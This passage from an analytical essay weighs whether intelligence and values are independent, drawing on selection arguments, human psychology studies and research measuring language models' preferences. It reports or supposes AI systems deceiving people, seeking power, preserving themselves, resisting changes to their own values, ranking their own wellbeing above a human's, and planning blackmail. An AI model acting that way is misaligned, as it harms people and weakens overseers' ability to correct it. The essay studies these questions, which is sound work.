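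Christiano also wrote that his examples mattered less than the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here". He would not have been especially confident in orthogonality even with no examples in mind. He thought that agents with unlimited computing power probably could have any goal, but that this had no bearing on efficiency.

### How much a handicap matters

How much these disadvantages matter depends on their size and on how closely matched the competitors are. In Christiano's toy race, the more productive of two projects wins. Productivity follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. With a typical spread of a factor of two, about two-thirds of projects have between half and twice the median productivity.

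Let p be the share of productivity that one project loses because of its goal, and let s be the spread. The difference between the logarithms of the two projects' productivities has a standard deviation of √2 × ln s. The handicapped project therefore wins with probability

Φ( ln(1 − p) / (√2 × ln s) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a five per cent handicap and a spread of two, ln 0.95 is about −0.051 and √2 × ln 2 is about 0.98. The result is Φ(−0.052), or about 48 per cent, which is the figure Christiano gave. The same formula gives the chances for other cases:

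| Productivity lost | Spread of 2 | Spread of 1.25 | Spread of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| 10% | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| 20% | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| 50% | 24% | 1% | almost 0% |

When luck varies widely, even a project that loses half its productivity wins about a quarter of the time. When the projects are nearly equal, one that loses 20 per cent almost never wins. A handicap also matters more when there are more competitors. In a race between ten projects with a spread of two, a five per cent handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 8.9 per cent, a reduction of about a ninth. With only one rival, the same handicap reduces its chance by about a twenty-fifth.

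The length of the competition matters most. Suppose each project draws a new productivity in every round, and the one with the higher average logarithm wins. With a five per cent handicap and a spread of two, a project's chance of winning falls from 48 per cent after one round to about 30 per cent after 100 rounds and about five per cent after 1,000. Land has in mind competition that never ends, so that every small advantage eventually matters.

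The effect of a handicap, though, depends greatly on whether it shrinks as agents grow. If two equally large populations of AIs copy themselves and one grows five per cent less in each generation, that one makes up only about 0.6 per cent of the total after 100 generations. If the handicap instead starts at five per cent and halves in each generation, because remembering what a paperclip is takes about the same effort however large the mind, the handicapped population settles at about 47 per cent. An argument for diagonality therefore needs a handicap that keeps pace with the agent's growth. Christiano's suggestion about sensory signals describes one, since it would take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. The April essay gives no reason to think that the effort of translating paperclips into physics would also grow with the agent.

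Christiano worried that people could easily persuade themselves that one approach to AI was ten per cent as effective as another when it was really 0.0001 per cent as effective. With a spread of two, a project ten per cent as effective would win about one race in a hundred, and one 0.0001 per cent as effective would practically never win. He therefore preferred to aim for approaches that lose almost no effectiveness as they grow, unless that proved impossible. He guessed that a handicap of only five per cent would make the future some tenths of a percentage point worse overall, and hoped that people could avoid even that with a little coordination.

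### Natural selection and selective breeding

Land and lumpenspace both assume that AIs will compete much as organisms do. Hendrycks (2023) argues for the same expectation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist from one generation to the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AIs could easily meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to many tasks, copy the ones that work and drop the others. A generation of AIs might take minutes instead of decades.

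In Hendrycks's example, most companies tell their AIs not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will have to copy it or lose business. Selfish AIs can therefore spread even if no one wants them to. Hendrycks thinks the most influential AIs will probably deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves unless people counteract this pressure, for example with better-designed goals and institutions that reward cooperation.

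*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so natural selection gave organisms ways of telling good from bad. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food, and an animal spits out a berry that tastes bitter. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for these mechanisms, "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad action before it kills the organism. Later selectors, such as foresight and moral norms, build on earlier ones.

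In organisms, knowledge and values evolved together. Bats have echolocation because it helps them find insects and avoid walls, and they have no use for a neutral description of the cave. Heylighen argues that artificial minds can't separate the two either, because of the "frame problem", the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent has to ignore nearly all of them, and he thinks values make that possible.

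The calculation is right, but it doesn't favour any particular values. Computers play chess far better than people do, using a learned or programmed evaluation of which positions are promising. This evaluation mixes knowledge with a goal, as Heylighen predicts, but the goal is only to win at chess. A program for the variant in which players try to lose all their pieces needs a different evaluation, but not a worse one. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would have to learn which things matter for making paperclips. If its knowledge and goal were hard to separate, people might struggle to give it a new goal later. This would be a problem for value loadability, but it wouldn't make paperclip maximizers impossible.

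Heylighen makes a more specific argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text that humans wrote. People rarely publish plans for murder and usually condemn it, so the most likely continuation of "Killing innocent people is" is something like "evil". In learning what people know, a model also learns what they value. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to these models, and that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding it with human flesh.

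This is a reason to expect language models to start with something like human values, but their values depend on the text and on the training that follows. The same method applied to the writings of a murderous cult would produce a model that continued the sentence differently. Human writing also includes many villains, and a good predictor has to predict what they would say next. Heylighen accepts that users can get round a model's safeguards and that a model's plan for reaching a harmless goal might include blackmail. He thinks better training can prevent this. If so, the makers' choices matter a great deal, which strong inevitability denies.

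He also argues that instrumental convergence fails because no agent could ever remove every obstacle to its goal. A list of obstacles to making paperclips would include termites, sunspots, rust and nesting birds, and each remedy would create new problems. But an agent can want more power without a complete list, as did the Roman emperors and medieval kings Heylighen himself cites as examples of ambition. The frame problem makes perfect planning impossible, but rough planning has often been enough, and it remains as dangerous as before.

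Hendrycks and Heylighen disagree mainly about who does the selecting. Heylighen thinks that people keep AIs that are useful to them, which makes AIs submissive and inclined to flatter their users. Hendrycks thinks that competition between companies and armies will take that choice away from people. The difference resembles the one between dogs, which people have bred for thousands of years to be friendly and obedient, and wolves, which are under natural selection and are neither. Dogs that have to fend for themselves face different pressures again.

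Heylighen agrees that the outcome could change if people let AIs copy themselves with variations, because selection would then favour the ones that made the most copies. He warns that these AIs might compete with humans for electricity, like a computer virus that could think. He would therefore not give AIs the ability to replicate.

Selection could well push most AIs towards one kind of goal, which would make pragmatic inevitability true. But the goal would depend on the environment, and might be pleasing users in one and copying themselves in another. A theory of selection can therefore predict an AI's values only from the conditions in which AIs compete, which people can still influence.

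## Evidence from human beings

Humans differ in both intelligence and values, so researchers can check whether the two are correlated in at least one kind of mind. If they are, researchers would still need to find out whether intelligence is the cause and whether it would have the same effect in a machine.

### Education and the Nazi scientists

Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. He compares it to people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. He thinks such minds are unusual because it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals. He therefore rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis and says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

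Aaronson's main argument is about education. If knowledge only helps people get what they already want, it is good to educate those who share your values and better to keep everyone else ignorant. Aaronson accepts that this is sometimes right. He writes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build its atomic bomb, had never learned how. But he believes that education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who agrees cannot accept the practical version of orthogonality.

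This conclusion is premature. Education may improve people's goals because teachers try to improve them, but teachers can also make them worse. The American politician John C. Calhoun graduated from Yale and used his learning to defend slavery as a positive good. Knowledge can also change what people do without changing what they ultimately want. Someone who already cares about suffering may turn against slavery after reading a former slave's memoir. One can therefore value education for humans, most of whom already have some sympathy for others, and still expect it not to improve the goals or behavior of a paperclip maximizer.

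Aaronson also calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He says the professors who supported Hitler were mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. In his view, the Allies won partly because their cause was more moral and so attracted cleverer people.

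There were other exceptions. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned for Hitler and against "Jewish physics". Oswald Teichmüller, a mathematician whose ideas are still important, led a student boycott of lectures by Edmund Landau, who was Jewish. The test was also flawed, because many of the scientists on Aaronson's list of Allied talent were Jewish and didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that wanted to get rid of them. Others, such as Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, came from Allied countries. A fairer test would compare brilliant Germans with average ones, leaving out everyone the Nazis persecuted.

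Dung responds to the same example with his distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. The physicists who saw through Nazism may already have cared about something it threatened. He adds that intelligence and final goals could be connected in humans and still be independent in AI, because the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning.

### Intelligence and generosity

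Some of the best data come from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) matched the scores of 1.2 million men with official records from middle age. They checked whether each man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, whether he had voted in the 2009 European election, and whether his household had owned a car that could run on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity.

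Men with higher scores were more likely to do all three. But clever men often have clever parents, who may also have taught them to give and vote. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared the twins within each of 5,890 pairs, who mostly shared a home and a school. The table shows how much the chance of each behaviour rose with each standard deviation of intelligence (15 IQ points).

| Behaviour | All men | Within pairs of twins |
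|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The smaller figures for twins suggest that family background accounts for much of the difference in voting and some of the difference in giving. They don't prove that intelligence causes the rest, since fraternal twins also differ in other genes. The result for cars only just reached statistical significance.

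These increases also start from a low base. Only about 17 per cent of the men had made a recorded gift, and even among men one standard deviation above average, only about 24 per cent had.

Giving money away also doesn't prove that someone cares about others for their own sake. Elinder and Erixson mention several selfish reasons, proposed by other researchers, why clever people might give more: they can more easily earn back what they give, they may want to show that they can afford it, and they may understand better that favours tend to be returned. If these explanations are right, intelligence changes people's instrumental goals without changing their final goals. In a separate survey of 581 men, those who were one standard deviation more intelligent rated themselves, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. This is closer to a measure of final goals, but it relies on people's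 opinions of themselves.

Laboratory experiments have had more mixed results. A common one is the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger who has no say. Elinder and Erixson cite nine studies of this and similar games. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no difference. The website Clearer Thinking found almost no correlation between IQ and the amount people said they donated (0.01) or the time they said they spent volunteering (−0.06), and could not explain why most other research disagreed.

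The selfish explanations fit one result particularly well. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but players who expect to meet again can gain by cooperating. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) of repeated games at various colleges. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more for every extra 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. A clever but selfish player would also have good reason to cooperate in these games.

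### Intelligence and moral opinions

Prejudice may be a better test of values, because people can be prejudiced without losing anything by it. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies with 27,011 participants and found an average correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow bell curves, someone of above-average ability has about a 56 per cent chance of being less prejudiced than average, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. The correlation with right-wing attitudes was −0.20, from 67 studies with 84,017 participants, though people disagree about whether weaker right-wing attitudes are a moral improvement.

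*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, which used two British data sets with 15,874 people, found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood. Conservative ideology accounted for most of the effect. Because intelligence was measured in childhood, prejudice probably didn't lower the test scores, but some early influence, such as a bad school, could have caused both the lower scores and the racism.

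Studies disagree about how intelligence relates to values in general. Anglim and Marty (2024) tested 15,552 Australian job applicants. Those with higher general intelligence put more weight on independence, kindness to people close to them and the welfare of everyone, and less on security, tradition and conformity. But Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found in two studies with 1,320 participants that people with higher ability rated every kind of moral principle, including care and equality, as less important. The job applicants had a reason to make a good impression, and the more intelligent ones may have been better at guessing what an employer would like.

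According to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, the Australian results for independence and kindness came entirely from crystallized intelligence, which depends on accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted only how much applicants valued security and tradition. This suggests that they learned some of their values along with their vocabulary. The Swedish data are evidence against this, since a test of logic was among the best predictors of giving and voting.

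Intelligence seems to make no difference to people's answers to some moral questions. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Participants' intelligence was unrelated to whether they thought the sacrifice was right.

### People who study ethics for a living

Perhaps intelligence improves people's values only if they use it to think about morality. Ethics professors do this for a living, so Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 151 professors in other subjects. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things, and checked some of the answers against what the professors did.

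The ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions but did not clearly behave better on any. For example, 60 per cent of them said it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors. This roughly fits the idea that moral reflection changes people's judgements more than their motives. However, people who find it hard to be good may be more likely to take up ethics, which could hide a real improvement in their behaviour.

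Philosophers also disagree about what is right. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned 1,785 of them. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties; and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. They agreed more on some practical questions. About 75 per cent thought capital punishment was wrong, and about 82 per cent thought abortion was permissible in ordinary cases. But they were split on eating meat, which 48 per cent thought was permissible and about 45 per cent thought was wrong.

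If intelligence and reflection reliably led to one set of values, we might expect more agreement than this. A believer in strong inevitability can answer that philosophers are not clever enough yet, just as mathematicians can disagree about a conjecture until someone proves it. The agreement that does exist is not strong evidence of convergence either. Most of these philosophers work in Western universities, where many people who have never studied ethics also oppose capital punishment.

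### From humans to machines

These studies suggest that intelligence and values are statistically related in humans, but they do not show that the same would be true of AI. All humans inherited similar brains from ancestors who survived by living in groups, and nearly all grow up among people who reward kindness and punish cruelty. Intelligence may help people learn what their society approves of, or act on sympathy they already have. An AI without such sympathy, or one that learned in very different surroundings, might use its intelligence for other ends.

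Surroundings seem to matter even among humans. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that in rich countries, more intelligent people are considerably more trusting, but that the relationship is much weaker in poorer ones. It suggests that where crime is common and institutions are unreliable, intelligent people have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile.

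A superintelligence would also be far outside the range that anyone has measured. In the Swedish data, each standard deviation of intelligence added about seven percentage points to the chance of giving to charity. If that trend continued in a straight line, the chance would reach 100 per cent at an IQ of about 275 and could rise no further. The trend must therefore change at some point, but data about humans can't show where, or whether the chance of giving would eventually fall.

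The same limits apply to counterexamples. Josef Mengele had doctorates in anthropology and medicine and carried out deadly experiments on children at Auschwitz. His case refutes the claim that everyone as intelligent as he was is kind, but not the claim that intelligent people tend to be kinder, just as a smoker who lives to 100 doesn't show that smoking is harmless. Nor does it refute strong inevitability, which is about far more capable minds, because an inevitabilist can always reply that Mengele would have changed if he had been intelligent enough.

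### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people nevertheless expect intelligence to improve a machine's morals. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an imaginary AI called OmegaAI. Some were told that experts had rated Tom's or the AI's intelligence as extremely high, and others were told it was very low. They then rated how moral they expected Tom or the AI to be, from 1 to 7.

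The average was 2.55 for the unintelligent AI and 3.49 for the intelligent one. For Tom, it rose from 4.25 to 4.85. Participants also expected a more moral Tom or OmegaAI to be more intelligent.

Calling an AI "moral" could mean only that it understands right and wrong, so Myers and Everett asked other participants separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to treat intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Participants still expected more intelligent agents to have better motives, though intelligence had a larger effect on how much moral competence they expected.

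In a further study, participants rated either an AI or a human, Tom, first with low intelligence and then after a breakthrough had made him or it extremely intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Myers and Everett find this surprising because humans depend on cooperation, so one might expect intelligence to affect their morals more than a machine's. The difference disappeared in the last study, which asked directly how much the breakthrough would change Tom or the AI.

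Some of the effect may come from the wording of the questions. One of the three questions about motivation was how fair the agent was, including how "unbiased and impartial", and someone could call an AI impartial without thinking that it cared about anyone. Rating the same agent twice may also have suggested to people that their answers should change, although the studies in which people rated an agent only once found the same pattern.

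The results don't show that most people believe in strong inevitability. Participants rated even the highly intelligent AI as less moral than an average person, and nobody asked them whether every sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. They seem to expect that more intelligent machines tend to be more moral, which is a much weaker claim and could be true.

Myers and Everett worry that people who expect intelligence to bring good motives will see less need for work on AI safety. They did not test this, and their participants also saw danger in more capable AI. In the last study, participants expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In an early study, those who read that AI would soon surpass humans rated its danger at 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.05 among those who read that it would not do so in the near future.

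## Comparisons of the values of existing AI models

If greater intelligence leads minds to the same values, language models' values should become more similar as the models improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Utility Engineering*, and also found that the models held some values that no developer is likely to have wanted. Critics have questioned how the researchers measured these values and whether the values affect anything a model does.

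### From forced choices to a utility function

The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. Because the answers vary between runs, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. In this research, a model "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it picks that outcome more often.

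There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them and used the answers to estimate two numbers for each outcome: its average utility μ, and a variance σ² that describes how much its utility fluctuates. This is called a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives the probability of choosing x over y as

Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

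where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations.

Suppose a model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over a horse 84 per cent of the time. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5, fit these answers, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the horse about 98 per cent of the time, since Φ(2) is about 0.98. If the model usually picks the horse instead, no set of utilities fits all three results well.

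The researchers tested coherence by keeping some pairs out of the fitting and checking how often the utilities predicted the choice. In the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its more frequent answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The random program scored 58.7 per cent on this measure because 20 random answers seldom split exactly evenly.

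Another test looks for circular preferences. If coin tosses settled the choice between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all trios would be circular. The paper reports that the rate fell below one per cent for the largest models. GPT-4o seems not to have reached that level. The conference version gives the logarithm of its rate as −1.61, which means about 2.5 per cent if the logarithm is in base 10, far below the 25 per cent expected by chance, and a higher rate in the other usual bases. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

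### More capable models gave more similar answers

The researchers compared every pair among 21 models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI by treating each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is 1 if the lists are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

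"Utility Engineering" also grouped each model with the four whose MMLU scores were closest to its own and measured how much utilities varied within each group. This variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend.

Two models can have opposite preferences and each be consistent, so coherence within models doesn't establish that their values converge. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios and found that only about 0.2 per cent of trios were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This shows that GPT-5.1 is coherent about teaching, but the study tested no other model, so it can't show whether models agree.

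Growing coherence can make models appear to converge when they are not. Suppose two small models have underlying preferences that correlate at 0.9, but random noise accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in each one's measured utilities. The measured correlation will be only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If two large models have the same underlying correlation but only 5 per cent noise, the measured correlation will be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. To separate this effect from real convergence, researchers would have to measure each model twice and check how closely the two sets of results match.

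The choice of outcomes matters too. The list includes receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A paperclip maximizer and a protector of human welfare would both want the larger sum and would probably both prefer to avoid the asteroid. Forced choices do not separate final goals from instrumental ones, so some of the similarity may just be the instrumental convergence that Bostrom predicts. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued situations partly for what they were likely to lead to.

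In the conference version, the researchers also acknowledge that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for example, may place little value on news of a cure. They report seeing little distortion from this in practice, but say that correcting for it could strengthen the finding of convergence.

### Values that nobody asked for

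Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' preferences on 150 proposals for American policy with those of politicians, whom they had another model imitate. Most of the AI models formed a tight cluster, which the researchers thought consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

The most widely discussed results are "exchange rates" between lives. The researchers asked models about saving different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

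These ratios depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If a is 0.3, saving ten times as many people adds only about 0.7 to the utility, so a difference of 0.7 between two countries becomes a ratio of ten to one. If the slope were half as steep, the same difference would become a ratio of a hundred to one. The order of the countries is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the ratios. The ratios come only from GPT-4o, so they don't show that other models shared its ranking.

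Other preferences also varied with capability. Models with higher MMLU scores were more opposed to gaining power by coercion (the correlation between score and liking for such power was −0.64). That is reassuring, but these models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which is a concern. If these answers reflect real goals, capability and values are not statistically independent in these models.

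### Whether the answers survive a different question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the results. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced A and B with labels such as red and blue, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

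The order of the options did affect close decisions. GPT-4o tended to pick A whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. The researchers interpret this as expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better. The same improvement would also be expected if the models simply had a bias towards one letter that was strong enough to decide close cases. Which explanation is right makes little difference to measuring the utilities.

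Allowing a neutral answer had a much larger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in the 11 countries from the original study. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. When "No preference" was added as a midpoint, it chose that answer for every pair. The paper concludes that the model constructs its answers to suit the question and that they don't reveal stable underlying preferences.

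That conclusion goes a little too far. An employer might say that all applicants are equal and still nearly always pick the man when forced to choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise similar. The forced choices would reveal a real tendency but exaggerate how much the employer cared about it. Also, if the answers were pure noise, utilities fitted to them would not predict new choices. But the result makes it misleading to say that GPT-4o "would trade" ten Americans for one Japanese person, since it declines to rank them when given that option.

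Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between people's responses in different countries. This doesn't contradict the earlier checks, because those averaged many choices between outcomes that were often very different, while survey questions require finer distinctions.

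The wording about saving lives was also ambiguous. The model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer, so it might compare two pieces of good news without assuming that one group would die if it picked the other. When a critic reran the experiment with wording that made the trade explicit, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to be about what each piece of news implied, but agreed that the models do not have a single utility function. Mazeika added that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. If so, the most disturbing ratios may appear only when a model answers without reasoning first.

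### Newer models

Later studies confirm that models' preferences are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between religions, animal species, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject.

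*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, describes the preferences as "generally pretty similar across models". Most were sensible, such as valuing elephants above cockroaches. But the models rated the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa well above those of Western Europeans, and the lives of atheists and Muslims well above those of Christians. The evidence that models from different companies share values their makers did not intend is stronger here than in the GPT-4o figures, although the models were again forced to choose.

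Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve (2026) had models divide money in games like the dictator game, and most favoured equal splits. The models' choices seemed to reflect a stronger aversion to inequality than people show in similar experiments. But when the researchers hid the social context of the game, the choices shifted towards maximizing the models' own payoff.

Models also differ in how they resolve conflicts and gaps in a developer's written principles, according to earlier research described in *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own study, 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The share of such answers ranged from 48 per cent for some models to 100 per cent for others. Models that agree when forced to choose can therefore differ in how often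 they express a preference when they don't have to.

None of these studies shows whether the newest models are more or less alike than those of early 2025. Zhou and Ackerman's models came mostly from Chinese companies, with none from Anthropic or Google, and compared different outcomes from those in *Utility Engineering*. The description "pretty similar" can't be compared numerically with the earlier figures. To find out, someone would have to test old and new models on the original 500 outcomes in the same study.

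A single model can have more than one set of preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern of internal activity in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that tracks which tasks they choose. According to MATS, a research training programme, largely the same pattern predicts choices when a model plays an evil character, whose preferences are opposite to those of its usual helpful character. The same internal mechanism can evidently support opposite preferences, although playing a character is not the same as having its goals. Comparisons between companies' models mostly compare the assistant characters those models play by default.

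### Choosing and acting

A final goal is supposed to guide what an agent does, and choosing between A and B is a very limited kind of action. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These questions were also hypothetical, so the result shows only that the models' answers to them often match their choices between A and B.

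Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences could motivate a model to work harder. They asked it to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models then judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome each was written for.

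The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because a direct appeal to try hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its share of wins to 61.2 per cent.

The purpose of the work did matter in one case, when success would fund something plainly harmful. Text written for such a cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against text written with no sponsor. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this result may reflect deliberate training more than values that emerged on their own.

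Other studies find that models' preferences predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. Mahajan and colleagues found that the method affects how well a model's answers about abstract values predict its choices in detailed dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the value rankings from the two kinds of question rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions. When they also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

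Even if models' rankings converge, their final goals may not. Two models could rank every country in the same order and never act on the ranking. They could also behave alike for a reason that has little to do with the ranking, such as a habit of doing what users ask.

### Four explanations of the similarity

If more capable models do have more similar values, despite these doubts, an inevitabilist would attribute this to intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues instead offer the hypothesis, which they did not test, that the similarity comes from overlapping training text. Developers train most large models on much of the same internet text, and if models absorb values from text, as Heylighen argues, a better learner will absorb more of them. Values would then converge as capability increased, but on whatever the text favoured.

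A third possibility is fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Developers tend to reward similar behaviour, such as being polite, refusing to help with crimes and avoiding harm, and larger models may learn this behaviour more thoroughly. All the models on the paper's list were chat models, so comparing them cannot show how much of the similarity existed before fine-tuning.

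Finally, models may learn from one another. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, and later models are also trained on AI-written text from the internet. An accidental bias in one popular model could spread to many others this way. This might explain why models from different companies share an odd ranking of nationalities, but so might a pattern in the human-written training text.

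Only the first explanation would support strong inevitability. If any of the others were correct, a developer could get different values by changing the text, the fine-tuning or the source of the answers. Pragmatic inevitability could still look true for a while if every developer kept making the same choices.

### A comparison that could tell them apart

Existing models are poorly suited to this because the more capable ones usually differ from the less capable ones in size, training text and fine-tuning all at once. Researchers would need to vary these separately. They could collect two bodies of text with little overlap, remove anything written by AI, and train small, medium and large models on each. They could then fine-tune copies of every model in two ways that reward different values, which would give 12 combinations of text, size and fine-tuning. To test the fourth explanation, they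 could train further copies on the answers of one of the 12.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Which models would become more alike |
|---|---|
| Greater intelligence | The larger ones, even with different text and different fine-tuning |
| Overlapping text | Those that learned from the same text, even before fine-tuning |
| Similar fine-tuning | Those with the same fine-tuning, but only afterwards |
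| One another's outputs | Those that learned from the same model's answers |

For example, suppose the values of two large models with the same training text and fine-tuning have a similarity of 0.9. If changing the text lowers the similarity to 0.8 but changing the fine-tuning lowers it to 0.3, fine-tuning matters more. To test the effect of intelligence, the researchers would look at pairs of models that shared neither training text nor fine-tuning. If the similarity was 0.1 for small models and 0.7 for large ones, and the difference remained after correcting for noise, inevitabilists could fairly cite the result.

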